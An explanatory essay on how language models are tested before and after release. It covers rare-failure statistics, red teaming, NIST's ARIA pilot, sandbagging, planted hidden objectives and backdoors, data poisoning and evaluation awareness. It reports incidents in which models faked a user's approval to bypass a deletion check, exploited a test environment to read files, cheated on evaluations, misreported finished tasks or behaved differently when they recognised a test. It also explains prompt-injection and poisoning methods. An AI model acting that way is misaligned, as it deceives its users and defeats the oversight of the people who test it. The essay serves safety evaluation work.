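# Testing language models before and after release: which stages catch flaws, and why developers skip them

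## The stages of testing and what counts as a vulnerability

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text how to produce more of it. These models run chatbots, coding assistants and a growing number of tools that act on a user's behalf. The companies that build them test them to learn what they can do and how they fail. Testing starts during training and continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Testers first examine the model alone, then a product that adds instructions, filters and databases, and finally the product in public use.

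A bank might have a customer-service chatbot that can look up account records. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a 2026 conference paper by Neumann and Singh, describes how such a chatbot is usually put together. One organisation supplies the model and another hosts it. The client's developers add safety filters and company knowledge, and users shape the result further as they talk to it. Each party generally sees and controls only its own part, so the bank cannot look inside the model, and the model's developer may not know what the bank has connected to it.

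### From first training to public release

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and their results. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are convenient examples to follow because their *System Card* (2026) is fairly frank and more than 200 pages long.

Training had two stages. During pretraining, the model learned from web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. This produced a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Post-training then turned it into an assistant. Anthropic saved snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, and tested them throughout post-training as well as at the end. It also kept a "helpful-only" version with reduced harmlessness training, which complies with requests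 that the finished model refuses.

"Base model" also has a looser sense. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, an article on the technology site The Decoder about the previous generation, describes the two products as sharing one base model and differing in their guardrails. Here "base model" means the model apart from the product built around it, and that model has already been through post-training. Using "base model" only in the strict sense and calling the post-trained one "the model" is safer, because results from one version do not carry over to another. For example, when Anthropic had the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 run simulated influence campaigns on social media, it received median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, while the fully trained version refused the same tasks.

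All of these are model-level tests, which examine the model alone, without the product's filters, instructions, tools or interface. Much of what developers publish comes from such tests. Anthropic notes that its alignment assessment, which looks for deception and similar misconduct, focused largely on the model rather than the Claude app or its other products.

The next stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) defines as the use of AI systems inside the companies that develop them. It often begins before any public release, and it also serves as a test because staff give the model real work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both a review before internal deployment and a system for monitoring internal use. For Fable 5.1, that monitoring found rare cases, fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, in which the model worked around a restriction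 to finish its task. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a made-up quotation from the user.

Internal deployment is itself a risk, and outsiders see little of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use their strongest models to automate AI research while external oversight stays limited. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models now include some reporting duties. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act itself covers internal deployment.

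The model then becomes part of a deployed system, which also includes the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the product), filters, document retrieval, tools, memory and interface. One model can be used in several deployed systems. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable went to the general public with extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos went to vetted organisations with looser filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions that followed in November.

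The system around a model can make it safer or less safe. Anthropic placed hidden malicious instructions in 110 web-browsing environments. Against Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts succeeded with the product's strongest safeguards off, and none succeeded with them on. In a coding test, a safeguard made the product less safe. A filter meant to catch cyberattacks sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Testers who examined only the model would have missed both effects.

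Neumann and Singh give a hypothetical case in which a system fails even though each part works as intended. An employee writes to a company's mental-health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the combined text as a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a passing bad mood.

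Public release often happens in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, rather than making it generally available, because its capabilities had increased so much. A staged release lets a developer observe real use before the model has many users. After full release, evidence comes from production traffic, flaw reports from outsiders, and repeated audits. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting system, argues that developers cannot find all the critical flaws themselves, particularly once people use a system in settings its makers did not anticipate.

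| Stage | What is under test | Typical test | A question about the bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Base model, checkpoints, helpful-only version, finished model | Model-level tests of ability and behaviour | Can the model write a convincing fraud letter? |
| Internal deployment | The model at work for the developer's own staff | Monitoring of internal use | Does the model get round approval checks? |
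| Product building | The deployed system | Red teaming with the filters, tools and records in place | Can a stranger extract someone else's balance? |
| Limited release | The deployed system and its first users | Pilots and field tests | Do customers act on wrong answers? |
| Public release | The deployed system in general use | Monitoring of production traffic, flaw reports, repeat audits | Which failures appear only among a million conversations? |

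In practice, the stages repeat, because developers update models after release and testing starts again at the first stage in the table with each new version.

### Three things that go by the name of vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets a model or system cause harm, whether through an attacker or in ordinary use. This is broader than the word's usual meaning in computer security. Longpre and colleagues define a "flaw", the broadest of several related terms, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, with or without malicious intent. They define an "incident" as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. They give "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same core definition, conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers tend to say "hazard" and security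 professionals "vulnerability". People who talk about vulnerabilities in language models can therefore mean different things, and the bank's chatbot could have at least three of them at once.

A bank's chatbot could be open to attack. Suppose it reads the documents that customers attach to their complaints, and a fraudster attaches a letter with hidden text telling the chatbot to send details of the account's last ten transfers to an outside address. When a bank employee later asks the chatbot to summarise the complaint, it follows the hidden instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Anthropic observes that any system that can both read private data and act on a user's behalf is exposed to it, and that the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because one message sent to a thousand inboxes works on every vulnerable agent.

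A chatbot could also misbehave without an attacker. For example, a customer might report a stolen card, and the chatbot might reply that it has blocked the card when it has not. Anthropic tracks such false reports of completed tasks as one of its measures of misbehaviour.

The last of the three is a dangerous capability, which does harm only if safeguards fail. The model behind the chatbot may be able to write a fraudulent letter tailored to each customer's recent payments, but it refuses when asked, and a filter backs up the refusal. Calling this a vulnerability is a loose use of the word. Under the definition in *FLARE-AI*, it would not be a flaw while the safeguards held, because nothing would yet allow a violation. Developers still have to test for it to know how much they depend on the safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical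 background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it released Fable 5.1 with filters against that use. A developer also cannot simply repair a capability like a bug, because the skill criminals use to find holes in software is also useful to the people who patch it.

Each of these needs a different kind of test. Red teaming looks for openings by having people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Because an attacker can keep trying, red teamers measure how the chance of success grows with repeated attempts. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, the chance of getting past Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. Tests for ordinary misbehaviour measure prevalence, the share of conversations in which it occurs, and this requires many conversations. If a fault turns up once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 300 has about a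 3% chance of finding it, while a bank that handles a million can expect a hundred cases. Testing capabilities requires elicitation, which means trying to draw out what a model can do, so Anthropic ran its influence-campaign tests on the version least likely to refuse.

Some incidents do not fit neatly into these categories. While an outside partner was evaluating Fable 5.1 before release, the model used a hole in the partner's test environment to read files it should not have had access to. This happened in one of thousands of trials. The hole was in the partner's software, and the model itself exploited it while trying to finish its assigned task. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had earlier done the same thing on the same evaluation.

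### What is tested, and by whom

An outsider caught that incident before release. Third-party testing is defined by who does the testing, not by what is tested, so it can happen before or after the developer has finished. An outside body can examine a checkpoint, a finished product or a year of production traffic.

Auditors distinguish between first, second and third parties. A first party tests its own work. A second party tests someone else's work in which it has a stake, usually as a customer. For example, Anthropic reported at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that customers with early access had run their own tests on it. A third party neither built the system nor sells it. The label depends on which system is being tested. A bank is a second party when it tests a model it buys and a first party when it tests its own chatbot, while a university laboratory is a third party to both.

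Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and brought in external evaluators for some of the rest. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the version 5.2 system card, lists in its contents a report from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers of audits. Governance audits examine the company's procedures, incentives and lines of responsibility. Model audits examine the model after its initial training, before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Application audits examine the products built on the model and continue after release. The paper recommends that independent outsiders conduct all three with the developer's cooperation. Internal auditors have better access,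 but they may collude with colleagues, and managers can ignore findings that threaten the business.

Mökander and colleagues also argued for auditing both the model and its applications, against the objection that model audits are unnecessary because harm happens in applications. Some risks appear only in the application, but others, such as those in the training data, are easier to address before many products are built on the model. The table above omits their governance layer because it tests the organisation rather than the software, but that layer is relevant to why companies skip tests.

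The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divided testing by method into three levels in its *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024). Model testing checks whether a system and its safeguards perform as claimed, red teaming looks for the conditions under which the safeguards fail, and field testing examines what ordinary people encounter during regular use and what they then intend to do about it. NIST later tried the scheme on seven applications from five organisations. Readers used to the developers' documents may misread NIST's terms. In the glossary published with the results, NIST (2025) defines "model testing" as putting a pre-defined set of prompts to a complete application, so even a NIST "model test" of the bank's chatbot would include its filters and its account records.

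## What decides whether a test finds a flaw

A test catches a flaw only if it reaches the situation that triggers the flaw, the model shows the flaw there, the grader recognises it, and someone acts on the finding.

Take the bank's chatbot that tells a customer it has blocked a stolen card when it has not. Test questions about mortgages will not reveal the problem. Questions about stolen cards may also miss it if the chatbot makes the false claim only when the card system is slow to respond. The reply is polite and plausible, so a grader reading the transcript needs the card records to know that it is false. Even if the grader catches it, the finding may go to a manager who has promised to launch on Monday and may be reluctant to delay.

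Suppose a test has a 50% chance of reaching the situation, a 20% chance of triggering the flaw there, a 60% chance of being graded correctly and a 90% chance that someone responds. These chances multiply, so the bank has about a 5% chance of fixing the flaw because of that test.

Old or narrow test material often fails at the start of this chain. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, to estimate how often newer OpenAI models misbehave in real use. Six kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work, seemed most connected to tasks in which a model acts through software. WildChat's mostly short chats include few such tasks, and the estimation errors for those six were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

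Testing the right situation once may not be enough either, because a model generates text partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured a prompt's "elicitation probability", the share of replies that show a given behaviour. They sent Claude 3.5 Haiku requests for dangerous chemical instructions, repeating each request at least 100 times. The model occasionally gave useful instructions in response to prompts it usually refused, so a single refusal doesn't show that it will always refuse. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would with a customer.

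Some graders see the tested model's written reasoning, while others see only its replies. Sheahan and Carroll had a second model grade replies first with the reasoning and then without it. Without the reasoning, average errors across the misalignment categories grew only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

False alarms also matter when a flaw is rare. If a flaw appears in one of every 100,000 conversations and the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, someone reviewing the flags from a million conversations will have to find about ten real cases among about a thousand false ones.

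### The arithmetic of rare failures

Let p be the prevalence of a flaw, and let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of real cases that the grader recognises. One randomly chosen conversation reveals the flaw with probability ps and fails to reveal it with probability 1 − ps. If n conversations are independent of one another, the chance that all of them fail to reveal it is (1 − ps)ⁿ. The chance of at least one detection is therefore

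1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ.

Suppose a flaw occurs in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 10,000 representative conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. If the grader recognises only half the cases, the chance of detecting the flaw is about 5%. In a model that handles 100 million conversations a day, the same flaw occurs about 1,000 times a day.

| Flaw occurs once in | Chance of a case in 1,000 tests | In 10,000 tests | In 1 million tests | Cases a day at 100 million conversations |
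|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10 |

According to Jones and colleagues, typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models receive billions of queries a day. Most tests are therefore in the left-hand columns of the table.

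The same formula gives an upper bound on how common a flaw could be when n tests produce no failure. The bound is the highest prevalence, p, that would leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing. With a perfect grader, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p the logarithm is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the flaw occurs in fewer than about 3 conversations in 10,000. Sheahan and Carroll applied the same reasoning to their 100,000 conversations and got about 0.003%. If the grader recognises only half the cases, the bound doubles, because the formula becomes 3/(ns).

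In practice, one case is rarely enough for anyone to notice a new kind of fault. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) looked for unknown misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations. They assumed that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types with a 5% chance of missing any of them. This gave a detection threshold of about 0.003% of conversations, or 20 expected cases in the sample. The rule of three would have given 0.0004%. Even the higher figure depends on the audit never overlooking a type with ten cases.

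The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A hundred rewordings of one question about stolen cards are a far weaker test than a hundred different conversations. When each prompt has its own elicitation probability, the term (1 − p)ⁿ becomes the product of (1 − p₁), (1 − p₂) and so on. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, but many small probabilities also add up. If 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, running each one once gives a 63% chance of at least one failure.

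Jones and colleagues used that pattern to forecast failures they had not yet seen. They took the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and converted them to a scale on which the highest value rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They then extended the line to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse forecasts. This is better than waiting for the failure, though a factor of ten is a wide margin. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, but attackers change their prompts in response to the model.

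### What adversarial prompts buy and cost

Testers can find rare failures with less testing if they choose prompts that are likely to cause them. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real user prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. Williams and colleagues published the results on these prompts for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, beside the rates they later measured in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use.

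| Unsafe content | Share of replies to challenging prompts | Rate per 100,000 replies in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

At a failure rate of 16.9% for violence, a tester needs 17 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At the rate in ordinary use, the tester would need about 22,000 conversations for the same chance.

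Results from challenging prompts, however, don't measure how often a failure occurs in ordinary use. Violent content was two and a half times as common as sexual content on the challenging prompts, but in ordinary use sexual content was eight times as common as violent content. The prompts produced no extremist content, though real conversations did. They were also a poor guide to whether a new model was better or worse than the last. Across three successive releases, the real rate of some kind of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the challenging prompts gave the right direction in seven of them, about as many as expected by chance.

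Programs that search automatically for the worst possible prompt make this trade-off more extreme. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss common ones because it covers the wrong kind of input.

Adversarial testing is still necessary because fraudsters choose their messages deliberately. If one hidden instruction reliably makes the bank's chatbot send out account details, the flaw is serious even if no ordinary customer has ever written that instruction.

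A statistical method called importance sampling lets testers see rare failures often and still estimate how common they are. The tester includes more risky conversations than occur in real use, then gives each one less weight to correct for the excess. Suppose stolen cards come up in 1% of the bank's conversations, and the bank makes them half of a 1,000-conversation test. Stolen-card conversations are then 50 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure among them counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. If five of the 500 fail, the estimated prevalence of these failures is 0.1 in 1,000 conversations, or one in 10,000. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

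The method works well in experiments. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues used it on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. For most requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same rate of harmful replies as 10,000 ordinary ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a program that finds where failures cluster and takes more of its later samples from those regions. It also mixes in some ordinary samples so that no single result can receive an enormous weight.

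But the tester has to know roughly where to look. If the chatbot also fails in conversations about joint accounts, and the skewed test contains hardly any, the few failures found there carry huge weights and the estimate becomes unstable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and says it can ruin an estimate even when the test produces plenty of failures. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), searches for inputs that trigger the rarest outputs often find none, and the estimate is then zero.

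### Independent and shared blind spots

Developers usually defend imperfect tests by pointing out that they run several. How much this helps depends on whether the tests miss the same flaws. Suppose three stages each catch 70% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 2.7% of flaws (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three. If all three miss the same flaws, 30% get through, the same as with one stage.

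In practice, testing stages probably miss some of the same flaws but not all of them. Suppose every stage misses the same fifth of flaws, the stages catch or miss the remaining flaws independently, and each stage catches 70% of all flaws. One stage then lets through 30%, two let through about 21%, and three about 20%. The third stage costs as much as the others but catches only about 1% of all flaws. A different kind of test that could catch the fifth that every stage misses would be worth far more than a fourth stage of the same kind.

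Two stages of testing can miss the same flaws because they use the same grading model, or because the same people decided what counts as harm. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) repeats the criticism that in-house red teams favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users might name. A product-stage test that uses the same categories as the model-stage test will tend to miss the same harms.

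Agreement between tests can be less reassuring than it looks. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat conversations. They then compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke deception, resistance to oversight and similar misconduct. The rankings had 11 models in common and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Such close agreement is odd because WildChat is mostly everyday chat, and some of its conversations consist only of a greeting.

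Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations without choosing between them. Ordinary conversations may contain a broad signal of safety that carries over to high-stakes situations, or both scores may mostly reflect common faults such as invented facts and badly judged refusals. If the second explanation is right, neither score provides much evidence about the rare and serious misconduct that Petri is meant to find, and a developer whose model passed both tests would have tested roughly the same thing twice. Replacing the grader with another OpenAI model barely changed the WildChat ranking, but two graders from one company could easily share a bias.

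### Three levels of testing on the same applications

Finding out whether different stages of testing catch different things requires running them on the same products. NIST did this in ARIA 0.1, the pilot of its ARIA programme, and published the results in November 2025. The pilot included seven applications from five organisations, and each application had to go through model testing, red teaming and field testing (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

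Each of the three scenarios was a harmless substitute for a real risk. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without revealing later episodes, which represented guarding dangerous or private information. In Meal Planner, it had to provide recipes that fit a user's diet, which represented serving different groups of people equally well. In Pathfinder, it gave travel advice, which represented the risk of confident falsehoods.

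Model testing used a fixed script of three prompts for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. One Meal Planner prompt was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by giving driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a public red-teaming event for the pilot in September and October 2024. It was open to any adult living in the United States, and Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled. Field testers used the applications to plan a meal or a trip, or to read about a series, and then filled in a questionnaire.

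NIST included ordinary users because an output alone doesn't determine whether harm occurs. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that an evaluator also needs to know whether people will see the output, how they will understand it and what they will do next.

Seven trained annotators judged 508 dialogues across the pilot. NIST converted their judgements and the testers' own answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the application would not do its job validly and reliably. This is broader than safety risk. An application's overall score was its worst score across the three levels. NIST (2025) published three examples.

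| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Pathfinder | 0.72 | **2.88** | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | **4.29** | 4.29 |
| C: Meal Planner | **6.30** | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application got its worst score at a different level of testing. Someone who ran only model testing would have thought application A nearly faultless, and one who ran only field testing would have found little wrong with application C.

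The detailed scores complicate this pattern. Application B did worst in field testing largely because its users were unhappy with it. They gave it 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but 0.0 for being unsafe. NIST counts a guardrail as broken if the application withholds permitted information or releases prohibited information. On broken guardrails alone, red teaming gave the worst score for A and B, model testing gave the worst for C, and field testing did not give the worst for any application. This is roughly what one would expect, since field testers were not trying to break anything. It suggests that ordinary users are better at finding that a product is unhelpful than that it is unsafe.

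Application C's scores are harder to explain. In model testing the annotators gave it 9.00 for failing to operate as claimed, against 3.15 in red teaming and 1.88 in field testing. In *Branching Out*, a paper by NIST researchers on the same three examples, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) attribute the high overall score to small samples. They offer three possible reasons for the gap between annotators and users. Users may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, the application may have struggled with single scripted prompts, or the script may not have resembled the way people plan meals. If the third reason is correct, model testing mostly found a fault in the script rather than in the application.

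Grading was also a weak point. The main set of annotations included 741 judgments about whether an application had broken its guardrails, and in 111 of them, about 15%, the annotators could not tell. These applications dealt with television plots and recipes, where the right answer is usually easier to establish than for a bank's records or a chemistry question.

These results come from small samples. Greenberg and colleagues count 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions across the three examples. The small samples limit the model testing results most. Even if an application answered five randomly chosen prompts perfectly, its true failure rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. NIST's five travel prompts were not random, and the agency did not intend them as a full test. In the pilot plan, Schwartz and colleagues had declared extensive model testing out of scope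 because they assumed developers had already done it. The pilot therefore cannot show how a developer's own model-level tests, with thousands of prompts, would compare with red teaming or field testing.

NIST warns against comparing the applications because each performs a different task and the scores do not yet account for uncertainty. The half-point difference between application A's red-teaming and field-testing scores may be noise. The scenarios also limit the conclusions, since an application that does not reveal the end of a television series may still reveal someone's address.

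ARIA 0.1 shows that the choice of test can change the verdict on the same application. It doesn't show how far the stages miss the same flaws, because its scores measure how badly an application did at each level, not what share of its flaws each level caught. Measuring this overlap would require an application with known flaws and a record of which level found each one. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run evaluations of this kind themselves.

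## Tests of the model before it is built into a product

Some of the model-level testing that NIST left to developers measures what the model can do. The rest examines what the model will do if it gets a chance to misbehave, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers a much harder scientific problem.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A capability test gives the model tasks with checkable answers and counts how many it completes. In cybersecurity, the usual task is a capture-the-flag exercise. The tester sets up a simulated network, hides a piece of data, the flag, on one of its machines, and asks the model to retrieve it. The model works alone, sometimes for more than a day, and a program checks the flag it returns.

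A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the tester gave it too little time, poor tools or a request it refused. In a process called elicitation, testers rule out these other explanations one at a time. They improve the tools, allow more attempts and raise the limit on computing power. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, raising that limit changes both the measured capability and how fast the field appears to be moving. Testers also use a helpful-only version of the model to remove refusals, since a refusal does not show whether the finished model is unable or unwilling to do the task.

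Only this kind of test can find a latent capability, because in ordinary use the safeguards hide it and few customers try to bring it out. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released new models with added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A capability test does not show how often people will misuse the ability, or whether the product's filters will stop them.

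Scores can also be too high if a model cheats, for example by looking up the answer instead of breaking into a network. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A test also stops being useful once models complete all of it, because a better model could not score any higher. Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, according to a table that the website Failure First compiled from the model's system card.

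A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To counter this, testers can fine-tune a copy of the model (give it a short round of extra training) on a few correct solutions and then repeat the test. A few examples cannot teach much of a new skill, so a large jump in the score suggests that the model already had the ability.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the institute tested whether sandbagging can be detected. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried ten detection methods and could not reliably tell these models from the honest ones. Methods that relied only on the models' replies failed when a sandbagging model imitated a weaker model well. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbagging models' full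 performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. Fine-tuning is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving it was there, which may be enough for a developer who only wants to know the model's real ability.

### Looking for planted flaws

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model cannot tell whether the model is sound or the audit was poor. Researchers address this by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who do not know what the flaw is to find it.

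*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether investigators could find a flaw deliberately trained into a model. Developers often train models with an automated grader that scores their replies, and such graders make mistakes. The researchers trained a model to pursue whatever the grader wrongly favoured, such as chocolate in recipes, and to avoid admitting this when asked. Of the four teams that investigated the model, the three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with it, did not. This suggests that such access matters a good deal, although four teams are too few for a reliable success rate and the fourth may have been less skilled.

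The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke the model into revealing its flaw, and inspected its internal calculations. These calculations produce long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate and simpler network, re-expresses each list as a small number of active "features" out of many thousands. Researchers label a feature by looking at which texts activate it. If a feature labelled "what graders like" becomes active when the model answers a question about recipes, the auditors have a clue to the flaw. Inspecting the calculations is the only one of these methods that could reveal something the model neither writes down nor acts on during the test. However, the labels are partly guesswork, and the evidence is often weak.

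Automated auditing agents do similar work without a human team. A researcher gives one model a concern to investigate, such as deception, and that model invents a scenario, plays the user, simulates any tools, and holds many conversations with the model under test. A grader then scores the transcripts. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had such an agent investigate the model with the grader-pleasing objective. A single investigation found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. An agent can cover far more scenarios than a human team, so its main advantage is finding odd behaviour that nobody thought to test for. However, its simulated tools are a guess at the real ones. An agent that simulates a card system for the bank's chatbot will probably not make it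 respond slowly, which was the condition that produced the false claims about blocked cards.

A planted backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, is harder to find through conversation. The trigger could be a meaningless string of characters that an agent might not produce in a million conversations. Before release, auditors have a realistic chance of finding a backdoor only by examining the training data or the model's internals.

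### Screening what the model learns from

Before training a model, developers screen the data by running a filter, often another model, over each document and removing what it flags. This is the only method that can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, since the others find that knowledge after the model has learned it. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that such filtering worked well on open-weight protein models and removed little beyond its target, but that fine-tuning might restore what the filter had kept out.

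Poisoned data is difficult to catch because an attacker needs so little of it. In 2025, researchers from the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They had expected larger models to need more poisoned documents, because those models learn from far more text. The backdoor they tested only made the models produce gibberish.

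A screen can also pass documents that look harmless one by one. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misbehave. They let Claude practise against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. In this stress test Claude was deliberately trying to beat the screen, so the result does not show that ordinary training data contains such material. But developers still have to test a model trained on screened data, because passing the screen does not guarantee that the data is safe.

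In the later stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Developers have to screen both the tasks and the model's attempts, which can reveal habits the model learned in training and when they began. After one of its models caused a serious security incident in July 2026, OpenAI searched old training records. It found that attempts to locate hidden files or grading code had become more common during the training run, and that the rewards had reinforced them. Anthropic searched its own training records for the origin of a habit of self-serving reasoning in its models. It found examples, but they did not become more common during training, and the company could not identify a single cause.

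### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a weakness of all methods that depend on the model's behaviour, because it may change that behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Researchers have several ways to measure whether a model can tell it is being tested. The simplest is to count how often its written reasoning mentions a test, but this misses cases in which the model recognises the test without mentioning it. Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the answers by the chance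 of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of humans scored 0.92.

Researchers can also look in the activations for signs that the model recognises a test. Failure First puts Claude Mythos Preview's unspoken awareness at about 29%. None of these measurements shows whether the recognition changed the model's behaviour. To find out, researchers have to suppress the relevant features, or make the scenario more realistic, and see whether the model then behaves differently. When Anthropic suppressed such features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

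The growth of evaluation awareness is hard to express in one number because each laboratory uses its own scenarios and measure. Models' written remarks about being tested have not become steadily more frequent. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing unprompted less often than the earlier Sonnet 4.5, yet both could tell tests from real use when asked. Models have also become better at investigating where they are. In April 2026, UK AISI described an AI agent that identified the institute by name, along with one of its human operators, from inside a closed test environment.

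How much recognition weakens a clean result depends on which tests the model recognises. Let a be the share of tests in which a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. Of n clean tests, only n(1 − a) are then evidence about real use, and the upper bound from the rule of three becomes 3/(n(1 − a)). If a is 29%, a thousand clean tests support a bound of about 0.42%, slightly weaker than the 0.30% they would support without recognition. But recognition is probably not spread evenly. A test for sabotage needs an elaborate staged scene, and a model might recognise 99% of such scenes. A thousand clean tests then provide about as much evidence as ten, and the true rate of sabotage could be as high as 26%. If the model recognises every scene, the clean tests provide no evidence about sabotage in real use.

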